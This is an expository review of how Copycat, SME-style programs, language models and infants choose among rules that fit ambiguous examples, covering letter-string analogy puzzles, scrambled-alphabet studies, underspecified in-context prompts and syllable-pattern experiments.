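Mitchell and Hofstadter consider wyz the insightful answer. The string abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and runs forward, while xyz, read from right to left, starts at the end and runs backward. If a corresponds to z, then c corresponds to x, so moving c one step forward to d corresponds to moving x one step back to w. The answer yyz also changes the leftmost letter instead of the rightmost, but it moves that letter forward, from x to y.

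To reach wyz, a solver has to replace "rightmost" with "leftmost" and "successor" with "predecessor". Hofstadter and Mitchell call such a substitution a *conceptual slippage* and argue that it needs a reason, or *pressure*, in the puzzle. Suppose aabc becomes aabd and the new string is ijkk. Changing only the last letter gives ijkl, which most people find crude because it breaks up the pair of k's. If "letter" slips to "group of letters", the answer is ijll. Some people also notice the pair of a's and match it with the pair of k's. The pairs are at opposite ends, so c then corresponds to i, and these people usually read ijkk backward and answer hjkk. The same reversal would turn ijk into hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call bizarre, because nothing about ijk suggests reading it backward.

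### How Copycat builds a reading

Copycat's roughly 60 concepts form a network called the *Slipnet*. They include the letters, "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Links connect related concepts, and a shorter link makes it easier for one concept to slip to the other.

Link lengths change during a run. Each concept has an activation level, which represents its current relevance, and some concepts also label links. For example, "opposite" labels the links between "left" and "right" and between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, all the links with that label shrink, so one reversal makes others more likely.

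Every concept also has a fixed *conceptual depth*, a number the designers chose to reflect how abstract the concept is and how hard it is to perceive directly. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deeper concepts lose activation more slowly and slip less easily.

Conceptual depth is part of Copycat's built-in prior, much as the preference for connected relations is part of SME's. Gentner's theory always treats relations as more abstract than attributes, but in Copycat, "first in the alphabet", an attribute of the letter a, is deeper than the relation "successor". This attribute is crucial for reaching wyz.

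The *Workspace* contains the strings and the structures the program has built on them so far. Bonds join neighboring letters, groups collect bonded letters into units, and bridges match items in different strings. Small pieces of code called *codelets* build and remove all these structures. One codelet may detect that two neighboring letters are the same, another may estimate how well a bond between them would fit with existing bonds, and a third may build the bond.

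The program picks the next codelet at random from a pool, with no central part directing the codelets, and those with a higher *urgency* have a better chance of being picked. Suppose one codelet with an urgency of 50 supports one reading, and ten codelets with an urgency of 5 each support another. Because the program picks in proportion to urgency, each reading has an even chance of getting the next turn. If it always picked the most urgent codelet, the first reading would get the next turn however many codelets supported the second. Active concepts can add codelets that search for more examples of those concepts, so after the program finds one successor bond, it is more likely to look for others.

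The *temperature*, which starts at its maximum of 100, measures how disorganized the current reading is. It falls as the program builds strong structures that fit together, and rises when they break. It also controls how random the program's choices are. If one object is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to choose it at a medium temperature. The chances are nearly equal at a very high temperature, and the odds are much greater than two to one at a very low one. Copycat therefore explores widely at first and chooses less randomly as its reading becomes more coherent.

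### A run that reaches wyz

Mitchell and Hofstadter show one run on xyz in detail. Codelets first match the a and b of abc with the a and b of abd, and build bonds within the strings. They also build a bridge from c to z, because both letters are rightmost, and the temperature falls to 76. Copycat isn't generally biased toward reading left to right, but in this run the change from c to d has activated "successor", which biases it in that direction.

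The program soon reads both abc and xyz as groups that move forward through the alphabet, and it matches them letter by letter. Its rule is "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and the temperature is almost zero. But when it tries to apply the rule, z has no successor. A low temperature indicates that a reading is coherent, but doesn't guarantee that the rule will work on the new string.

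The failure sends the temperature back to 100, which makes it easier for existing structures to break. It also strongly activates the concept of the letter z, and activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet". After several unsuccessful attempts to reorganize the strings, the program builds a bridge between a and z. That bridge requires two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first in the alphabet" to "last in the alphabet". Before the failure, the program had not treated these alphabetic descriptions as relevant.

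With a matched to z, the program begins to read xyz from right to left, and the temperature drops to 60. It goes on to match c with x and the forward order of abc with the backward order of xyz. The final reading contains these slippages:

| In abc | In xyz |
|---|---|
| leftmost | rightmost |
| first in the alphabet | last in the alphabet |
| rightmost | leftmost |
| rightward | leftward |
| successor | predecessor |
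| successor group | predecessor group |

The program uses these slippages to translate its rule. "Rightmost" becomes "leftmost" and "successor" becomes "predecessor", so the new rule is "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz. The slippage from "first" to "last" doesn't appear in that rule, but without it the program would not have matched a with z. Mitchell and Hofstadter report that on most runs the bridge between a and z never forms or quickly breaks.

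### The most common answer and the best one

Copycat makes many random choices, so it gives different answers on different runs. In 1989, Mitchell and Hofstadter reported that wyz was rare and that xyd, xyz and yyz were all more common. By Mitchell's 1993 book on the program, the order had changed. Burns and Holyoak (1994), in *Competing Models of Analogy*, cite the book for xyd as the most common answer and wyz as the second. They also compare Copycat's answers with people's, using studies by Burns and by Burns and Schreiner.

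| New string | Copycat's most common answers | People's most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| kji | kjh, kjj, lji | kjh, kjj, lji |
| xyz, with xya forbidden | xyd, then wyz | wyz |

The agreement on kji is impressive because people also gave many other answers. On xyz, people most often gave the answer that Copycat's designers consider insightful, while Copycat usually used the literal rule "replace the rightmost letter by d". The same rule turns ijk into ijd, an answer that people rarely give and that Hofstadter and Mitchell attribute to smart alecks. Forbidding xya may have helped people by hinting that the puzzle had a cleverer solution. Mitchell and Hofstadter warn against comparing frequencies too strictly, because they did not design Copycat to model how people handle letters in particular.

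Mitchell and Hofstadter were more interested in which answers Copycat rated highly. After building temperature into the program, they realized that the final temperature of a run could roughly measure the answer's quality, since a good answer should rest on a coherent reading. Their 1990 paper, *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, gives the average final temperatures for about 650 runs in which abc became abd and the new string was mrrjjj.

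Most people change mrrjjj to mrrkkk, replacing all the j's with k's. But the groups of letters in mrrjjj have lengths one, two and three, which increase in order just as the letters of abc do. Increasing the last length by one gives mrrjjjj. The table lists Copycat's answers from most to least common.

| Answer | What changes in mrrjjj | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | The group of j's becomes k's | 42 |
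| mrrjjk | The last letter becomes k | 52 |
| mrrjjjj | The last group grows from three letters to four | 14 |
| mrrjkk | The last two j's become k's | 49 |
| nrrjjj | The first letter becomes n | 40 |
| mrrjjd | The last letter becomes d | 56 |
| mrrjjj | Nothing, because there is no c | 65 |
| mrrddd | The group of j's becomes d's | 54 |
| drrjjj | The first letter becomes d | 56 |

In Mitchell and Hofstadter's figures, the most common answer clearly does not have the lowest temperature. But the four rarest answers all have higher temperatures than the five most common ones, so an answer's frequency is some indication of its quality. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than the one Mitchell and Hofstadter make, since they see no correlation between frequency and temperature and conclude that obviousness and elegance are independent. Temperature is also an imperfect measure of quality.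 The answer nrrjjj scores slightly better than mrrkkk, although Mitchell and Hofstadter describe nrrjjj as downright bizarre.

People also seem to distinguish the obvious answer from the best one. According to Mitchell and Hofstadter, many find mrrjjjj more satisfying than the usual mrrkkk once they notice the pattern in the group lengths. The intended answer is mrrkkk if "intended" means what most people would infer, but mrrjjjj is the better candidate if it means what the designer would endorse after seeing the alternatives. A learner that copied people's most frequent answers would learn mrrkkk, even if most of those people would prefer mrrjjjj once they saw it.

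### Whether the description already contains the answer

Copycat's designers also used it to argue against SME and similar programs. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that making sense of a situation is a fundamental part of thinking, and that programs which start from hand-coded descriptions leave it out because the people who write them have already selected and prepared the relevant information.

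In the xyz puzzle, a researcher could describe abc as a group that starts at one end of the alphabet and moves away from it, and describe xyz the same way, reading from right to left. A matching program could then easily get to wyz. But the researcher would already have done the difficult part, which is thinking to read xyz from right to left. The reason to read it that way comes only from comparing xyz with abc and finding that the obvious rule fails.

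Chalmers and colleagues also conclude that perception cannot be separated from other cognitive processes, even in principle. If they are right, a separate program for matching finished descriptions, such as SME, is the wrong kind of model.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied six years later in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They agree that comparison can change how people describe things. In an experiment they discuss, people saw a figure with three clear prongs and a bump that might be a fourth. People who compared it with a three-pronged figure said both had three prongs, and people who compared it with a four-pronged figure said both had four.

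Forbus and colleagues think the two processes can be separated despite such effects. Breathing and circulation also depend on each other, yet researchers have learned a great deal by studying them separately. A program could start with a cautious description of the figure, compare it with the other figure, then use the result to decide whether to count the doubtful bump. They add that Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat separates the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them.

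Their main evidence is PHINEAS, a program by Falkenhainer that uses SME as a component. In one example, PHINEAS receives a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick into cold water, but it has no theory of heat. It retrieves a case in which flowing liquid equalizes two pressures, and SME matches the pressures with the temperatures. PHINEAS then proposes a new process, similar to liquid flow, to explain the temperature changes.

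That proposal leaves gaps, such as what counts as a path for the heat. PHINEAS fills this gap using general knowledge that a path is a kind of connection and that an immersed object touches the liquid around it. It may also make further comparisons. Finally, it simulates the new process to check whether the process explains the original observations.

PHINEAS is a good answer to the claim that separation is impossible in principle, since a general matching program helps it extend its own descriptions. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about hand-coding, because it still starts with a description of the brick in terms of quantities and their changes, and its designers supplied the physical concepts it uses to elaborate that description.

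### Copycat's own built-in knowledge

Forbus and colleagues also turn the complaint against Copycat, whose flexibility they see as another form of hand-tailoring. Its designers chose which concepts to link, how long those links are at the start and how deep each concept is, and they could adjust these settings until the program gave appealing answers. For example, Copycat could not have reached wyz if nobody had linked "successor" with "predecessor".

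They propose a puzzle to show how narrow this flexibility is. If abc becomes abd, should "Mercury, Venus, Earth" become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? SME could choose Mars by matching the order of the letters with the order of the planets' distances from the sun. Copycat could not, even with complete information about planets, unless someone had already added a link between those two kinds of order.

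But SME similarly depends on its input, since it normally matches only relations with the same name. In another of their examples, it can match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if both descriptions use GREATER, but not if one uses LOUDER and the other uses BIGGER. So SME can match letters with planets without a special link between them, but only if their descriptions use common terms.

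Forbus and colleagues also compare the programs' sizes, since Chalmers and colleagues had said that models like SME used very small representations. PHINEAS has 174 relational predicates and Copycat has 26. In sample problems, PHINEAS works with 88 relations between entities and Copycat with 15. Forbus and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are rough, but they make it hard to argue that Copycat handles more complex descriptions. The original complaint, however, was about who chose what to describe, which the counts do not measure.

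Burns and Holyoak had already tested a general matching program, ACME, on Copycat's puzzles. ACME looks for the set of matches that best satisfies several competing constraints, and they gave it only concepts that Copycat also has. Without further guidance, it changed xyz to zyw. Some people give this answer, but Copycat cannot, because it would have to swap the two ends of the string and then swap them back. When Burns and Holyoak set ACME to favor matching the start of one string with the end of the other, it produced wyz. When they removed information about successors and predecessors, it produced xyd.

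Burns and Holyoak point out that favoring a match does not give ACME the answer, since the program still has to work out the rest. That is fair, and it supports the view that a general matching process can handle these puzzles. But Copycat has to discover for itself, after getting stuck, that it should swap the ends, whereas the researchers supplied that step to ACME. The result therefore also supports Chalmers and colleagues' point that much of the difficulty can lie in choosing how to see the situation.

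Copycat's vocabulary limits which rules it can find. Burns and Holyoak report that people fairly often change mrrjjj to mrsjjk, replacing every third letter with its successor. This rule fits the example because c is the third letter of abc. Copycat can never find it because its designers gave it no procedure for linking every third letter.

Each side's criticism of the other's program is therefore sound. SME's success at matching ready-made descriptions is poor evidence that a program could have found those descriptions. Copycat finds its own descriptions, but it may succeed because someone chose its vocabulary for a single kind of puzzle. Chalmers and colleagues do not show that describing and matching are inseparable, nor do Forbus and colleagues show that SME could discover the backward reading of xyz on its own.

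The two groups also disagree about how to test such models. Hofstadter held that casual conversations with a few friends could establish whether a program's answers, and the way it reaches them, seem plausible. Forbus and colleagues object that this makes it hard for researchers to find out when they are wrong, and that people cannot observe all of their own thought processes. The objection has some force for mrrjjjj, because the claim that people find this answer more satisfying rests on the designers' own report.

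Copycat cannot show how a solver might acquire its concepts, because it begins every run in the same state. In people, solving one letter puzzle changes which answers they prefer on later ones, according to a 1996 study by Burns that Forbus and colleagues cite. They also describe a 1990 experiment in which Kotovsky and Gentner asked four-year-olds whether black-grey-black goes with big-little-big or with a sequence such as big-big-little. The children chose at chance at first, but they could learn to see the match after intensive practice with each dimension separately, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. Forbus and colleagues suggest that children gradually come to describe different dimensions in common terms. If so, children learn at least some of what the designers of SME and Copycat had to write in by hand.

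## Letter puzzles and other ambiguous examples given to language models

Language models have none of Copycat's built-in concepts for solving letter puzzles. The original GPT-3 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a web corpus of more than 400 billion tokens. If such a model turns ijkl into ijkm after seeing abcd become abce, its preference for the successor rule must have come from training. Researchers then argued for about three years over whether that preference extends to any ordered set of symbols or only to the familiar alphabet, which appears so often in the training text.

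### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) introduces a new set of puzzles based on six kinds of change.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd becomes abcde |
| Successor | abcd becomes abce |
| Predecessor | bcde becomes acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde becomes abcde |
| Repair the sequence | abcwe becomes abcde |
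| Sort | adcbe becomes abcde |

In the simplest puzzles, the new string differed from the example only in its letters. Harder puzzles also changed the string's form, for instance by doubling every letter (iijjkkll), reversing the order (lkji) or using numbers.

GPT-3's odds of giving the correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, mostly because it did better on the simplest puzzles. Both did worse on puzzles with more alterations, and they tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle (a correlation of 0.7). GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that required applying a change in letters to words, such as applying the change from abc to abd to "cold cool warm".

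### A scrambled alphabet

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training text might have contained similar puzzles, a possibility that Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review. Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order at the top of each prompt. They also changed the step from one letter to two, so that repeating a familiar run of letters would not help.

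A puzzle from the later exchange uses their alphabet, printed here with a space after every tenth letter:

xylkwbfztn jrqahvgmuo pdicse

The string qahv becomes qahm, and the solver has to change kwbf in the same way. The first three letters of the example stay the same. Counting from the left, v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The letter f is 7th, and two places further on, past z, is t. The intended answer is therefore kwbt. As with abc and abd, other rules also fit the example:

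| Rule | Result for kwbf |
|---|---|
| Move the last letter two places forward in the scrambled alphabet | kwbt |
| Replace the last letter by m | kwbm |
| Replace every v by m | kwbf |
| Move the last letter nine places back in the ordinary alphabet, with z before a | kwbw |

With both modifications, GPT-3 scored below 10% on extending a sequence, successors and predecessors, and repairs. It did about as well as before on sorting and removing repeated letters. Hodel and West point out that every letter of the answer to these two tasks is already in the string, so they don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet. The 121 students they tested did about as well on the modified puzzles as on the originals.

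Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how much they scrambled the alphabet. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a sequence of symbols. They tested 263 people and three models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and unfamiliar alphabets.

| Alterations to the form of the new string | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
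|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the ordinary one. The models' accuracy fell, especially with symbols.

People's accuracy fell by more than half after a single alteration. Scoring may explain some of that drop. The Copycat studies found that when abc becomes abd and the new string is kji, people commonly answer kjh, kjj or lji. An answer key that accepts only one of these marks the others wrong.

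### Counting or analogy

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled puzzles test counting as well as analogy. The solver has to work out where each letter stands in a list of 26, and language models of that period were bad at counting. Webb and colleagues therefore tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It generally used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to.

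On 120 puzzles, the performance of GPT-4 with code did not differ significantly from that of 196 people (p = 0.496), while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than the people did. The result was nearly the same with a newly scrambled alphabet, so GPT-4 had probably not memorized the published puzzles.

Counting was clearly a large part of the difficulty, but perhaps not all of it. Lewis and Mitchell asked their models for the letter before or after a given letter in the unfamiliar alphabets, and the models usually answered correctly. The models could still fail on puzzles that used the same steps. But a model that can find one letter on request may make mistakes when it has to compare several.

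The reply also found that 23 of the 50 errors made by GPT-4 with code (46%) followed an unintended rule that fitted the example. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors did. In one puzzle, xklyw becomes xylkw, and the new string is hrqaj. The intended rule, sorting the letters by the scrambled alphabet, gives jrqah. Swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, but gives haqrj.

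The errors were spread very unevenly. GPT-4 with code got none of the 20 repair puzzles right, and in 16 of them it followed a valid alternative rule. One of Hodel and West's puzzles shows how this can happen. The string xlwrt becomes xlwft, and the new string is tjphg. The intended rule replaces whichever letter breaks the sequence, giving tjqhg. A solver who looks up positions could instead notice that the fourth letter has moved back five places, and answer tjpng. Someone who gives this answer can count and has found a relation between the letters, but not the one the puzzle-setter intended.

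### Newer models on the same puzzles

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models the scrambled-alphabet puzzles from the reply. Each model attempted 100 puzzles of each kind at each step size, 1,200 in total. GPT-5.4 ran at its high setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

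| Model | Step of one letter | Step of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in Webb and colleagues' experiment scored 51.5% with the two-letter step. Four of the five models beat them, and GLM-5.3 scored well below them. A scrambled alphabet is evidently no longer an obstacle for language models in general. However, the study used only one scrambled alphabet, and puzzles based on it have been public since 2023, so some of the models may have trained on them. A new alphabet would be a better test. Effort also affected scores. At its low effort setting, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% with the one-letter step.

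Repairs were again the most common weak point. With the two-letter step, Kimi-K3 got 48% of them right, GLM-5.3 got 7% and Qwen3.8-27B got 3%, although Qwen averaged about 75% on the other five kinds. Long and colleagues don't identify the cause. GPT-4's record suggests that these models may often have found a different rule that fitted the example. The published accuracies can't confirm this, because they count both tjpng and a random string as wrong.

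### What one answer key leaves out

Webb and colleagues used their own intuitions to decide the correct answer to each puzzle. Two pairs of critics kept the same answer key so that the results would be comparable, though both acknowledged that such puzzles have more than one correct answer. GPT-4 sometimes replied that the pattern was too uncertain to give an answer, and the researchers ran it again until it gave one.

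A score of 99% therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can find the rule a puzzle-setter wants, at least when the prompt looks like a puzzle. It doesn't show how strongly the model favors that rule, or what it would do where two rules seem equally natural. A low score is even less informative about preferences, because it doesn't separate wrong answers that reveal which rule the model chose from those that don't. According to Donvito and Lieto, the errors Lewis and Mitchell identified included answers that replaced the last letter with a fixed character, much like Copycat's xyd, and answers that followed no discernible rule.

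Another option is to score the rule itself. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) generate reasoning problems with many valid hypotheses and rate a model's hypothesis higher if it is both correct and as simple as possible. This allows more than one valid hypothesis but assumes that simpler is better, and many people who answer mrrkkk in the Copycat puzzle would disagree with that assumption once they notice mrrjjjj.

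### Two features that predict the label equally well

Researchers can test which of two rules a model prefers by giving it examples that fit both, then testing it only on inputs where the rules give different answers. Suppose a prompt contains positive movie reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0. The labels could depend on sentiment or on topic. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because its label would be 1 under the sentiment rule and 0 under the topic rule.

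Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts like this from existing collections of text. Each prompt had 16 labeled examples, and each test used 1,200 distinguishing examples. A model with no preference would follow each feature half the time. They compared the GPT-3 model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions.

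Both versions had a strong bias toward sentiment over topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a particular word. They differed on pairs of sentences where the usual task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. The table shows how often each model used a rival feature instead.

| Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
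| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Second sentence longer or shorter than the first | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Second sentence contains a negation | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| The two sentences share their words | 69.5% | 39.2% |

Davinci strongly favored the rule based on the text's genre. Text-davinci-002 favored the logical relation between the sentences in every row. Si and colleagues suggest that its instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, it had learned which question people usually ask about such pairs, which is useful as long as the user is asking that question.

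The researchers then tried to steer the models toward a chosen feature. When the labels were the names of the genres instead of 0 and 1, text-davinci-002 sorted by genre (government text or fiction) 95.5% of the time. Steering toward shared words was much harder. The most effective method raised the use of that feature by only 12.7 percentage points, to 51.9%.

Examples that contradict the unwanted rule ought to be the strongest evidence against it, but they produced the weakest results. Si and colleagues used them for eight of the 16 examples in a prompt. Averaged over all the rival features, text-davinci-002 still followed the wanted feature only 51.6% of the time, up from 30.5%. In the Bayesian calculation for abc and abd, one such example reduces the unwanted rule's probability to zero. A learner that allows for mislabeled examples would need more than one, but eight out of 16 is a lot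 to attribute to error. The model seems to have relied more on which task the prompt resembled than on whether its rule fitted the labels. Template explanations after each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark", worked better, raising the figure to 64.3%.

### People and models with the same ambiguous prompts

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same prompts, whereas Si and colleagues did not test people. If "The researcher is in the museum" has the label X and "The bear is in the meadow" has the label Y, X could mean that the sentence mentions a human or that it mentions an indoor place. The label on a sentence about a researcher in a meadow would distinguish the two. The study used six features in three pairs, and a new person for each prompt so that nobody could learn from earlier ones.

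When the instruction did not name the relevant feature, people and many models scored about 50% after two examples, the score expected if nothing favors either rule. The exception was negation, which people identified correctly every time, though neither the instruction nor the examples singled it out. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, may find negation especially salient. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and the best models came close.

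The ranking changed when the instruction was uninformative and participants had to learn from up to 20 examples, with the correct answer given after each one. Text-davinci-002 significantly outperformed people, so people's strong expectations do not make them efficient at using distinguishing examples. People may also have done worse simply because online participants typing X or Y were not paying full attention. All the models did considerably worse than an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out the rival feature and then makes no more mistakes.

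Only models that were both large and trained on human feedback did well. Tamkin and colleagues greatly improved models without that training by fine-tuning them on a small number of ambiguous prompts that demonstrated the intended generalization. The improvement carried over to features not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts did not have this effect, which suggests that the models needed practice at choosing between rules.

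*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on prompts where the answer copied from a nearby example conflicts with the answer that follows from combining information across the whole prompt. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer consistent with the rule. The models that preferred the rule-consistent answer were also more accurate. Training on synthetic documents containing definitions of word endings, followed by questions about them, shifted models toward the rule, so this preference is at least partly learned.

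### Relations or lists of attributes

These studies show which feature a model follows but offer it few relations to choose from. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task with many. The learner sees sets of objects that vary in size, color and shape, and must work out which ones are "wudsy", an invented word. Of the 112 rules, 34 combine attributes, as in "circle or blue", and the other 78 also involve the rest of the set, as in "the same color as another object". Loo and colleagues described the objects to the models in words and compared the results with data from an earlier experiment on people.

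In the last quarter of each run, people labeled 83.5% of the objects correctly. Gemma-7B, a small open model, scored 84.0%, and GPT-4 scored 81.3%. Judged by accuracy alone, people and the two models seem to learn similarly.

Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule at each step. The stated rules agreed with the labels it gave about 96% of the time, so they are a fair guide to what it was doing. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases for rules that combine attributes, but never for the 78 rules that depend on the other objects in the set. GPT-4 tended to list attributes of the objects that had been wudsy so far. When the true rule was "the same color as another object", it proposed large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that are not green. That rule fit only 39% of the labels GPT-4 had already seen.

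This looks like the opposite of a relational prior, but nobody has comparable statements from people. Loo and colleagues think that people, too, may sometimes use long lists of attributes, because they don't expect an object's label to depend on its neighbors. GPT-4 is also old by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for newer models.

The clearest difference between people and models appeared after fine-tuning. When Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on people's responses, including their mistakes, it explained 84.8% of the variation in people's responses to new lists of objects. Training it on the correct labels instead made it more accurate, but it explained only 57.6%. Even the version trained on people's responses stayed near chance on "the same color as another object", which people learned well.

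### One rule or several at once

People may also differ from models in how firmly they settle on a rule. In the *number game*, a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few of them and judges which others it would produce. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. After seeing a single number, such as 15, people generalized to both nearby numbers and multiples of 5, while the model mostly accepted only 15.

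Bazigaran and Sohn used Bayesian models to look for the reason. If the program picks numbers at random, a rule that covers n numbers gives each of them a probability of 1/n. The rule "only 15" gives 15 a probability of 1, while "multiples of 5", which covers 20 numbers, gives it 1/20. A learner that ignores priors and takes the rule with the highest likelihood will never generalize beyond 15. Of the strategies the researchers tried, this one matched o1-mini's answers best and people's answers worst. People's answers looked more like an average over several plausible rules, weighted by their probabilities.

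*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments. Larger and newer models responded more like people. Still, on experiments presented as text, the best models' average responses explained only 59% of the variation in people's responses, whereas the responses of one half of the participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's. Repeated runs of the same model also gave nearly the same answers.

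Such uniform answers do not show how strongly a model favors its rule. Suppose the examples in the number game are 15, 35 and 39, and a model is asked whether 41 belongs. The number 41 fits the rule "odd numbers" but not the rule "numbers from 15 to 39". A model that answers yes in every run might give "odd numbers" all of the probability, or only somewhat more than the other rule. Because the runs varied so little, Wu and colleagues also asked the models to state a distribution over the possible answers and compared it with the spread of people's responses.

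## Syllable patterns in infants and in neural networks

Language models have trained on huge amounts of text before they see a letter puzzle, and the adults in these comparisons have been to school. Neither group can show which rules a learner favors at the start. Psychologists have therefore played ambiguous examples to infants, and AI researchers have trained small networks from scratch on data they control completely.

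In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds can learn a pattern of repeated syllables and recognize it in new ones. Each infant listened to about two minutes of synthesized three-syllable strings. Some heard only ABA strings, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others only ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti". A and B can be any two different syllables, so the ABA rule requires only that the third syllable match the first and differ from the second.

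The infants then heard test strings made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed on one side while a string played, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked toward it. On average, infants looked for 9.0 seconds when the string had the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds when it had the familiar one. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. In another experiment, all 16 infants told ABB apart from AAB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so the infants were not just reacting to its presence.

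Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants can represent rules with variables. A learner that only tracks which syllables tend to follow which cannot use those patterns when every syllable is new. The researchers also simulated a simple recurrent network, a type of neural network then popular in language research, and it could not tell the two kinds of test string apart.

### Strings that fit two rules

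Marcus and colleagues used 16 different strings for each pattern. In *Decisions, decisions*, Gerken (2005) asked what infants would learn from a less varied set. The table shows the AAB strings from the 1999 study.

| Repeated syllable | Then di | Then we | Then je | Then li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| le | leledi | lelewe | leleje | leleli |
| de | dededi | dedewe | dedeje | dedeli |
| wi | wiwidi | wiwiwe | wiwije | wiwili |
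| ji | jijidi | jijiwe | jijije | jijili |

Every string in the di column fits both AAB and a narrower rule, "a repeated syllable and then di" (AAdi). The strings on the diagonal (leledi, dedewe, wiwije and jijili) all fit AAB, but only leledi also fits AAdi. Gerken played two minutes of the column to some nine-month-olds and two minutes of the diagonal to others. In each group, half the infants heard the syllables in ABA order instead, such as ledile for leledi.

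The table shows how long infants listened to the test strings. Each row is a separate group of 16.

| Strings heard first | Test strings | Familiar pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | All new syllables, such as kokoba and bakoba | 13.51 s | 10.14 s |
| Column | All new syllables, such as kokoba and bakoba | 10.74 s | 10.18 s |
| Column | New syllables with di, such as kokodi and kodiko | 9.33 s | 6.25 s |

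Infants who had heard the diagonal distinguished the two patterns in new syllables (p = 0.03). Infants who had heard the column did so only when the test strings also contained "di" (p = 0.04). Gerken concluded that these infants had learned only the narrower rule.

The experiment does not show whether that narrower rule was AAdi or just "ends in di", since an infant who had learned either would have preferred kokodi to kodiko. Testing a string like kopodi, which ends in di but has no repetition, would have distinguished the two rules. The direct test of whether the column and the diagonal had different effects was not significant (p = 0.11), so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the separate results suggest.

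### Why the narrower rule gains

AAB was the intended rule in the sense that the 1999 designers had it in mind, but an infant who settles on AAdi after hearing only the column of strings ending in di may be reasoning well. Gerken (2010), in *Infants use rational decision criteria for choosing among models of their input*, explains why, using an argument from the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths. If AAB were the true rule, it would be a suspicious coincidence that every string ended in di.

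The coincidence is easy to calculate. AAB allows all 16 strings in the table, and AAdi allows four. If a speaker picks at random from the strings that a rule allows, each string in the column has a probability of 1/4 under AAdi and 1/16 under AAB. Four independent picks multiply these probabilities:

(1/4)⁴ ÷ (1/16)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256

The four examples therefore favor AAdi by 256 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 after only one string from the column. By Bayes' rule, a learner that had considered AAB a hundred times more probable than AAdi would now favor AAdi by 2.56 to 1. According to the *size principle*, each new example favors the rules that allow fewer possibilities, among those that fit all the examples. If the speaker never repeats a string, the four examples favor AAdi by 1,820 to 1, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four strings from the 16 and only one way to choose four from the column.

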